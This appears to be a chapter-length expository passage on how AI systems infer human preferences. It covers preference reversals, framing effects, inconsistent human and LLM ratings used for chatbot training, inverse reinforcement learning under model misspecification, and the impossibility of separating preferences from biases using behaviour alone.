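People's choices can also depend on how the options are described. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of this group took the certain option, although it left 200 people alive and 400 dead in both versions.

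In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments, ran this one on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. Each person in the original experiment saw only one description, so the experiment showed that the wording affected the group's choices, but not that any one person held two conflicting views. Some researchers also suspect that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", in which case the two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing.

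The designer's agent could run into the same problem with a folder of 600 drafts. It could describe the same plan as "I can save 200 of these" or "I will have to delete 400 of these", and the designer might approve the plan with only one of those wordings.

### Opinions that change between interviews

People sometimes change their answers to the same question. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, examined a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which would be odd if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion,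 and researchers call their answers non-attitudes.

The figure of 13 in 20 would fit a population in which 30 per cent of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. It would fit equally well if everyone had a fixed opinion but misreported it 22.6 per cent of the time, since 0.774² + 0.226² is also 0.65. A third interview wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both 47.5 per cent of people would give the same answer all three times.

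Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most of the instability in survey answers came from vague questions rather than missing opinions. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged people's answers to several questions about the same issue, so that errors would partly cancel out. People's positions then looked much more stable. Researchers agree that single survey answers are unstable but disagree about how many people lack an opinion.

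### Four explanations

Someone who gives two conflicting answers may have a stable preference and have made a random error. They may have a stable preference that depends on the context, like the guest who takes an apple only if it isn't the last one. They may have built a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brought to mind. Or they may have no preference and have answered because somebody asked. These explanations predict different results when a researcher asks again:

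| Explanation | Same question again | Same question in other words | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers scatter around one value | They scatter around the same value | The preference |
| Preference that depends on context | Same answer in the same context | Same answer, unless the wording changes something the person cares about | One preference for each context |
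| Preference built while answering | Similar answer if the same things come to mind | Answer follows what the wording emphasises | Depends on the mix of wordings |
| No preference | Unrelated to the first answer | Unrelated to the first answer | Nothing the person wants |

Two answers are rarely enough to separate these. A researcher needs to question the same person repeatedly, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer, and to vary the wording separately from the timing. Other behaviour also helps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect a real preference to predict what someone does and to fit with their related attitudes. They also note that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know", which suggests some had been answering without an opinion.

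A preference that depends on context is harder to distinguish from one built while answering, since both change with the circumstances. One test is to show the person both of their answers. The dinner guest would defend both choices, because taking the last apple is rude. Someone who sees both descriptions of the disease may decide that they made a mistake. Nine of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students revised their answers, and two stood by them. Somebody still has to decide whether a revised answer is better than the original or just the result of pressure from an experimenter.

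### How far random error can explain reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic had considered whether mistakes alone could explain their results. They assumed that three probabilities were the same for everyone: the probability of truly preferring the safer bet, of making an error when choosing, and of making an error when pricing. No values of these probabilities could produce the results of any of their three experiments, so they rejected error as the only cause.

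That test ruled out one simple model of error. If people differ from one another and make more errors when choosing than when pricing, error can produce almost exactly what the 173 students did. Suppose 93 per cent of people truly prefer the riskier bet. They price it higher 95 per cent of the time, but choose it only 52 per cent of the time. The other 7 per cent truly prefer the safer bet and favour it 95 per cent of the time in both tasks:

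| Bet chosen | Bet priced higher | Error alone (%) | 173 students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | Safer | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Safer | Riskier | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| Riskier | Safer | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Riskier | Riskier | 46.0 | 45.9 |

Nobody's preference changes in this example. Reversals go mostly one way because most people truly prefer the riskier bet and make most of their errors when choosing between the bets.

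*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general reply to the claim that reversals disprove stable preferences. In its model, each person has one true value for a gamble, say $20. When pricing the gamble, they report $20 plus or minus an error. When choosing between the gamble and a sure $22, they value the gamble at $20 plus or minus a different error. If errors are equally likely to go up or down, this person will price the gamble below $22 more than half the time, and will also choose the sure $22 more than half the time. But they might do so 55 per cent of the time in one task and 90 per cent in the other.

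A stable preference therefore requires only that the two percentages fall on the same side of 50, not that they be equal. The same holds for a group if people's true values are spread symmetrically around the average and their errors don't depend on those values. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, under a few additional common assumptions, the percentages will match only if the sure amount equals the group's average value. For decades, researchers had treated any mismatch as evidence against stable preferences, although stable preferences would usually produce one.

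They then re-examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people both chose between options and priced them. People favoured the safer option more in choices than in prices in 72 per cent of the earlier experiments and 80 per cent of the recent ones. The traditional test, which looks for any difference in this direction, rejects stable preferences in 56 per cent of each set. The new test rejects them in only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the recent ones. If the researchers assume only that each person's errors are symmetric, it rejects them in 3 per cent of the earlier experiments and none of the recent ones.

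Reversals by themselves therefore don't show that people have no stable preferences. But the new test doesn't show that preferences are stable either, because it uses only group totals and can easily miss a real change. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to that person's own prices, and assumed that values and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments.

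Even there, only about half of the groups fit the usual account, in which people are more cautious when choosing than when pricing. The other half were more cautious when pricing. People tended to be more cautious when choosing if they compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two outcomes, and more cautious when pricing if the gamble had three. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that any of these rejections could mean that their assumptions about errors are wrong, not that preferences changed. The prices in their data were lopsided around the average, which violates one of those assumptions.

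Some of the 1971 evidence is also hard to explain as error. My example with the 173 students works only if most people choose almost at random. Yet those students rated the strength of their preferences at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and gave equally high ratings when they reversed. Choices in the second experiment weren't close to random. People chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the riskier bet had the larger possible loss, but 34 per cent when it had the smaller one. They seem to have given losses more weight when choosing and prizes more weight when pricing, as one would expect if people build at least part of a preference while answering.

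When the designer's choice and price conflict, the agent has reason to gather more evidence, but not to conclude that the designer doesn't care. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and prices. In their data the two were related, and prices were more precise, assuming that preferences are stable.

### Ratings used to train chatbots

Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and the usual methods assume that a rating reflects something the person wants. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this assumption on two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various requests.

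They first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs among 683 in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same chatbot answer, and a person can reasonably rate different answers differently. In an appendix that draws on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate is 55 per cent.

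To test whether ratings were stable over time, the researchers narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 with identical prompts, answers and chatbots. One person had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences built while answering, 4 as mistakes in doing the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They based this largely on the content, reasoning that no real preference about a greeting could explain such different scores. But someone who thought the greeting was fine but used the scale carelessly would give the same ratings.

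The test of wording used PluriHarms. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to mean the same thing, 16.7 per cent of people's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to the other. In four more pairs, one request was clearly worse than the other, but in 7.9 per cent of cases people rated the milder one more harmful by over 15 points.

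Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether raters' inconsistency affects the group's judgements. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of their ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

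Filtering raters this way would give a developer a noticeably stricter chatbot, but it isn't clear that it would be closer to what people want. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them will also give varied ratings. Random error could also explain why inconsistent raters seem more lenient, because a person who thinks a request deserves 95 has far more room to err downwards than upwards.

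The published figure of 18.6 per cent also needs some care, because it may combine two separate counts. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. The majority judgement changed on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (about 11 per cent) when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they came from the less consistent half. Together, the two counts come to 18.7 per cent. Any selection of raters would also be expected to change some judgements, because some prompts have only a narrow majority.

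Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their classifications required judgement, one researcher alone decided which requests meant the same thing, and they had only seven pairs of requests. They chose the 44 PRISM cases because the ratings conflicted, so these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also say that a person with no preference and one with a very unstable preference can behave identically, and that a consistent rater may still be answering a different question from the one the developer meant. It remains unclear whether removing inconsistent raters improves a chatbot's training. They expect that people have stable preferences in many tasks, especially when one answer is clearly better.

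Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8 per cent of the items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeated items would identify raters whose answers are close to random, but wouldn't explain why. Developers could also let people answer "unsure", since someone who has no preference about a greeting currently has to invent a number.

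### Language models in place of people

Another option is to have a language model estimate what people would say instead of asking them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a written description of someone's preferences, then asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For the first kind, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. For the second, they were given two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the two items equally good.

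Suppose a model estimates that room A, which costs $150, is worth $200 to the person, and that room B, which costs $180, is worth $250. The person would gain $50 from A and $70 from B, so the price of B could rise by $20 before the two were equally good. If the model instead estimates that B would have to be $15 cheaper to match A, no single set of values fits all its estimates, and an agent would book a different room depending on which estimate it used.

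The researchers asked every question 15 times and compared the averages. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 per cent of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 13 per cent, the model clearly favoured one item when asked one kind of question and the other item when asked the other kind. Even the set of values that best fitted a model's answers was typically off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

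Random variation between attempts can't easily explain the difference between the two averages, because averaging removes much of it. This variation is also easier to rule out with a model than with people, since a model can answer the same question 15 times without remembering its earlier answers. However, the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy, which may be wrong for someone on a tight budget. It also used only one wording for each kind of question.

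A developer who replaces inconsistent human raters with a language model therefore still has to deal with inconsistency. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so their results don't show whether models are more or less consistent than the people they stand in for. They advise checking a model's judgements against real people's where possible, which applies to the designer's agent too. If the agent asks a model twice how much the designer values the old drafts and gets conflicting answers, at least one must be wrong. Matching answers could both be wrong, because the model may consistently predict that the designer would happily delete the drafts when the real designer would not.

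## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

An AI system can watch a person for years and still misread what they want if it is wrong about how they choose. Researchers call this mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and the person's actual behaviour misspecification. The standard models assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random error. But people also make systematic mistakes, which more data won't average out.

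### Temptation

Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to someone and a healthy meal is worth 10, but the café that serves the meal is three steps beyond the doughnut shop. The person divides each value by one plus the number of steps until they get the food. This is a simple form of hyperbolic discounting, which seems to describe people better than a constant discount factor does.

| Steps before the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Meal |
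|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 / 6 = 1.00 | 10 / 9 = 1.11 |
| 4 | 6 / 5 = 1.20 | 10 / 8 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 6 / 4 = 1.50 | 10 / 7 = 1.43 |
| 0 | 6 / 1 = 6.00 | 10 / 4 = 2.50 |

The person sets out for the meal and changes their mind on the way, although they have learned nothing new about the meal or the doughnut. Someone with a constant discount factor would never do this. If the factor is 0.9, the meal is worth about 1.2 times as much as the doughnut, however far away they both are. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1955 proof that no other kind of discounting rules out such reversals.

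Suppose a method that assumes a constant discount factor of 0.9 is applied to this person's choices at the doughnut shop. At that moment the doughnut is worth 3.5 more to them than the meal, so if they are otherwise Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, they stop for it 97 per cent of the time. Given that a doughnut is worth 6, the method solves 6 − 0.9³ × meal = 3.5 and estimates that the meal is worth about 3.4 instead of 10. An assistant that used this estimate to choose the person's lunches for next week would order doughnuts every day, and observing more visits to the shop would only increase its confidence in the wrong estimate.

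Watching the person order in advance would reveal the problem. From five steps away, they choose the meal 53 per cent of the time, but the method predicts 11 per cent. A constant discount factor cannot make someone prefer the doughnut up close but the meal from a distance.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a method that considers temptation as an explanation of a person's behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. A consistent person who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the closer branch, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking, so a method that assumes consistency has to treat her route as random error.

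Evans and his co-authors allow for two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. Alice is naive and doesn't foresee giving in. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The method applies Bayes' rule to combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness. From Alice's walk it infers that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist. Beth's detour could also mean that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

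In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on a third, taking the route that avoids temptation. The method, which allows for temptation, gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. This is weak support for the method's result, since 27 people out of 50 is close to an even split. The two percentages also measure different things, because if all 50 people had thought there was a 59 per cent chance that the person preferred the café, all 50 would have chosen it.

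A larger experiment gives better support. In it, 120 people saw earlier trips to the café and then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. But Alice and Beth are invented, so the ratings show only that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and people can misjudge each other's motives.

Sophisticated people are especially easy to misread because they may avoid the tempting situation. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. With the same discounting as before, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone deciding at home. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person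 predicts this and doesn't join. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor of 0.9 would expect anyone with these rewards to join, and would conclude that the sophisticated person cares less about fitness than they really do.

### When a bias makes people easier to read

Researchers can measure how far an inferred reward is from the true one only if they know the true one, which they never do for a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with eight departures from perfect rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting.

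Assuming that these people were Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a small grid walks to a modest reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A method that assumes they considered both will infer that the distant reward isn't much better.

When the method used the correct model of a person's bias, though, biased people often revealed more about what they wanted than rational people did. Seven of the eight departures from rationality improved the inference at some strength. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned well ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared about speed, so merging revealed nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers tried to overtake if they cared a lot about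 speed and merged if they didn't. Of four possible reward functions, the true one had a typical probability of about 25 per cent after the method was applied to the drivers who planned furthest ahead, which is no better than a guess. For the most short-sighted drivers, the probability was about 50 per cent.

In many cases, knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was enough to get much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But each simulated person had only one bias, and Chan and colleagues point out that real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered.

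### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A method that instead attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and an AI system acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

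Shah and his co-authors tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids, half of whom also chose somewhat randomly. The table gives the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Average over all 12 kinds (%) | People who always choose best (%) |
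|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes people always choose best | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Network that learns the bias, with some true rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Network that learns the bias, with no true rewards known | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Exact calculation instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 |

Averaged over all 12 kinds of people, learning the bias did much better than the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias, which is true for people who always choose best. With them, the exact calculation earned about 10 points more. But it did badly with random choices, earning only 8.7 per cent with Boltzmann-rational people. The study didn't include an exact calculation that allowed for randomness, which might have done well throughout.

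The network could learn the bias without any known rewards only because its starting point was the assumption that people are close to rational. Without that assumption, the average fell to 2.6 per cent, because many combinations of a bias and a reward function explain the same behaviour.

These are early results. The network design dates from 2016, and a newer one would probably plan more accurately. More importantly, neither the 2019 nor the 2021 study inferred anything from real people's behaviour. In 2024, Skalse and Abate still listed empirical study of misspecification as future work.

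### Options the person did not see

A method can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. Suppose the designer moves some old files to the archive disk, and the agent wants to know whether they care about those files. The drive can also compress files in place, but the designer has never noticed this. With invented numbers, the options are worth:

| | Delete | Archive | Compress |
|---|---|---|---|
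| Designer who cares about the files | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Designer who doesn't | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of designer are equally likely beforehand, and both are Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1. If they know only about deleting and archiving, one who cares will archive 73 per cent of the time and one who doesn't will archive 27 per cent of the time. Archiving therefore raises the probability that the designer cares from 50 to 73 per cent.

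An agent that assumes the designer knew about compression calculates these chances as 11 and 21 per cent. It lowers the probability that the designer cares to 35 per cent, reasoning that someone who cared would have compressed the files. But the designer didn't know about compression and had chosen the safest option they knew of.

Other mistakes about the options do no harm. If the agent wrongly thinks the designer considered printing every file, which would be worth −5 to either kind of designer, the probability stays at 73 per cent. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) ran simulations where the robot assumed the wrong set of options. Some errors were very harmful, but under certain conditions the expected regret (the value lost by not following the best policy for the true reward function) was zero. Freedman et al. suggest that a robot could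 look for choices that make little sense given the options it has assumed, and then check those options with the person. The designer's agent could ask whether the designer knew about compression.

### How much error each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define precisely what it means for a model to tolerate an error. Let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the way the person really turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R), and the method looks for a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model is ε-robust to misspecification with g if:

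1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε.
2. Whenever f gives two reward functions the same policy, the distance between them is at most ε.
3. The person never follows a policy that f treats as impossible.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition is the most important, and requires every reward function the method might infer to be close to the true one. The second requires the method to work when the assumed model is right, and the fourth requires only that there is an error to tolerate. The distance again runs from 0 (the same ranking of all policies) to 1 (opposite rankings), and is about 0.5 for largely unrelated reward functions. A small distance guarantees that an agent using the inferred reward function will have little regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

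An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), worked out which errors still let a method get the best policies, or the whole ranking, exactly right:

| Assumed model | Finds the best policies if | Ranks every policy correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | Cannot guarantee this, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
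| Causal entropy maximisation | No simple condition known | The person follows this model, with any β |

A designer who usually archives, but deletes more often when tired, meets the Boltzmann condition for finding the best policies as long as archiving really is best, though the method may misjudge how much better archiving is than deleting. The person at the doughnut shop does not meet the condition, because they usually stop even though the best action with a discount factor of 0.9 is to walk on.

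None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in either, the inferred reward function may be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be. A year earlier they had presumed that if both were nearly right, the inferred reward function would give nearly the right policies.

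This happens because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering some state and takes away 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 the two cancel, but with a factor of 0.89 they leave a gain of 10, which is more than enough to reverse the choice between archiving and deleting. Wrong transition probabilities can have the same effect. If a successful copy is worth 1,000 and a failed one −1,000, an attempt is worth 0 on average when half of copies succeed, but 20 when 51 per cent do.

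A third result is that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Someone with a β of 1 who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee will choose tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If they value coffee at 0.01 more, they will choose tea 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point can therefore get the preference backwards, which counts as a distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward has this weakness, including Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation.

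### From the worst case to ordinary cases

A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantees these theorems are about. Real preferences are unlikely to include a bonus of 900 that a penalty of 1,000 cancels one step later. A method that favours simple reward functions could rule this one out, along with the odd rewards on the slippery grid. Mixing up tea and coffee also matters little if the person barely minds which they get, but someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly could produce the same percentages.

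The designer's drive shows how much the damage can vary even with an ordinary reward function. Suppose the observer knows that each week is worth 1 with the files archived and 0.7 with them deleted, and has correctly worked out from the designer's rare deletions how much better archiving is overall. Only the reward for an evening of copying, truly −2, is left to infer. The observer's discount factor is too low by 0.01:

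| True discount factor | Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | −1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | +13 |

In the first row the error hardly matters. In the second, the observer concludes that the designer enjoys an evening of copying as much as 13 weeks of having room to work. An agent with that reward function would keep trying to copy files to a disk that had stopped working. Small differences in a weekly discount factor compound, so two errors that look equally mild can have very different effects. A factor of 0.99 keeps 59 per cent of a reward's value after a year, and 0.98 keeps only 35 per cent. People often plan over months or years, so a method that steps forward a week at a time needs a very accurate discount factor.

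Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence, and making plans that allow for errors in the inferred reward.

Accurate predictions do not prove that a reward function is right. The taxi model from 2008 matched most of each driver's route, although its account of how drivers choose was surely too simple. Such a model is good enough for suggesting routes, where the aim is to do what drivers already do. But Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still fail to identify what they value, and an assistant that relied on it would help them get more cigarettes.

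## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

An assistant that brings the smoker more cigarettes has mistaken a habit for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes nothing about how people choose can't avoid this error by inferring their preferences and mistakes together from what they do, however much behaviour the observer sees.

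Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner, their name for a behavioural model, turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. If the person's policy is π, a pair fits when p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't add any information.

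### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, which is a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π, so the pair fits. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof "trivial". Behaviour can rule out only planners that could never produce it.

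Suppose someone can have cake or fruit after lunch and always takes the cake. At least three pairs fit:

| Reward function | Planner | Predicted choice | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake 1, fruit 0 | Chooses the best option | Cake | Bringing cake |
| Cake −1, fruit 0 | Chooses the worst option | Cake | Bringing fruit |
| Cake 0, fruit 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Cake | Neither makes any difference |

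An observer who starts with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent for these explanations will have the same probabilities after a thousand lunches, because each explanation predicted cake every time. For this observer, bringing cake is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average, compared with 0 for fruit. An observer who started with 30, 60 and 10 per cent would value bringing cake at 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and would bring fruit, and watching more lunches would not reduce the disagreement between the two.

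A cleverer experiment doesn't help either. If the café starts charging for cake, someone who likes it will pay up to a certain price and then stop. But someone who hates cake, hates keeping their money and always chooses what they like least will stop at the same price.

This is a deeper ambiguity than the one that remains when the observer knows the planner. In that case, watching the person in a second environment could show whether the designer minds copying files. Here π can already cover every environment, and every reward function still fits. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

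P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), added up over all planners p

The likelihood on the left is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They call such assumptions normative. One example is "people usually choose food they like", which is why people reject the cake-hater explanation.

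A similar result holds for the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log odds that a rater chooses answer A over answer B as

log odds = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

The default covers anything that favours an answer regardless of its merits, such as a familiar format. If raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the log odds are 1. That fits a reward difference of 1 with an attention of 1 and no default. It also fits a difference of −2 with an attention of 0.5 and a default of 2, where B is better but A looks better at a glance. Xing proves that if the defaults can be anything, every set of rewards fits the data, so neither more comparisons nor a prior over rewards can identify the right one. If we assumed there were no defaults, we could at least tell which answer in each pair is better.

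Economists face the same difficulty with beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together, but that researchers who know the rewards can infer the beliefs. Researchers inferred how professional tennis players think each kind of serve affects their chances by assuming a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, but nobody can look up the designer's reward for keeping a draft.

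### How much a wrong guess can lose

Armstrong and Mindermann next consider an agent that has to act for someone whose reward function could be anything. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted information about their reward:

maximum over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × maximum over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and Reg(π, R) is its regret if the true reward function is R. The left side is the agent's regret if the true reward function is the worst possible one for its policy. The right side is half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. So whatever the agent does, it risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

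In the cake and fruit example, the largest possible regret is 2, which comes from bringing the option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An agent that always brings cake can have a regret of 2. An agent that tosses a coin gets 0 on average when it could have had 1, so its average regret is only 1. No policy can guarantee less, because a policy's regret under a reward function and its regret under the reverse add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. That gap is 2 here, so at least one of the two regrets must be 1 or more.

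The bound does not show how likely such a loss is. An agent can expect to do well by bringing cake if it believes that people who hate cake and always choose badly are very rare, but that belief must come from something other than the lunches.

In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), one reviewer saw little novelty in this part of the paper's argument, because a planner that distorts a person's rewards plays the same role as the corruption that Everitt and colleagues studied. The reviewer advised giving more weight to the second result, which concerns simplicity.

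### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. The same rule, known as Occam's razor, might seem to eliminate the explanation that a person who chooses cake hates it and always picks the worst option, because that explanation sounds needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then construct three pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate, because each merely restates the behaviour. Suppose the designer has deleted some drafts because they wrongly believed that a backup existed:

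| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces the person's policy, whatever the reward | The designer doesn't care about them |
| 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | The designer wanted exactly this |
| −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Deleting them was a mistake, like everything else the designer does |

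None of these degenerate pairs would be useful to an agent trying to help, but all of them have short descriptions. Suppose the shortest program for the designer's policy takes a million bits, and that converting a policy into a degenerate pair, or a pair into its policy, takes at most 50 more. No pair that fits can be shorter than 999,950 bits, because running its planner on its reward function would then produce the policy with a program shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050 bits, so it is at most 100 bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

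Simplicity also fails to distinguish a planner p and reward function R from their reverse, −p and −R, because the reverse takes only two more minus signs to describe. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so both pairs produce the same behaviour. Suppose the designer values their drafts and sometimes deletes them by mistake. An account in which they hate their drafts and usually fail to delete them fits their behaviour equally well.

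These steps do not all have the same standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Theorem |
| Every policy for the agent risks at least half the largest regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate and reversed pairs fit the behaviour | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, and reversing a pair adds little | Theorem for "reasonable" programming languages; the case that ordinary languages are reasonable is informal |
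| The account people would accept is more complex than the degenerate pairs | Conjecture, with qualitative arguments |

### The choice of language

A "reasonable" language is one in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary programming languages are reasonable, because finding the best action in them takes little more than a loop and a comparison. They concede that some languages are not. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true account of the designer and every other account takes millions of symbols. Choosing the simplest account would then give the right answer, but only because the language's designer already knew it.

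"She meant to save the file but slipped" seems simple to an English speaker because English has short words such as "slip", "habit" and "temptation". Writing a program that recognises a slip is much harder.

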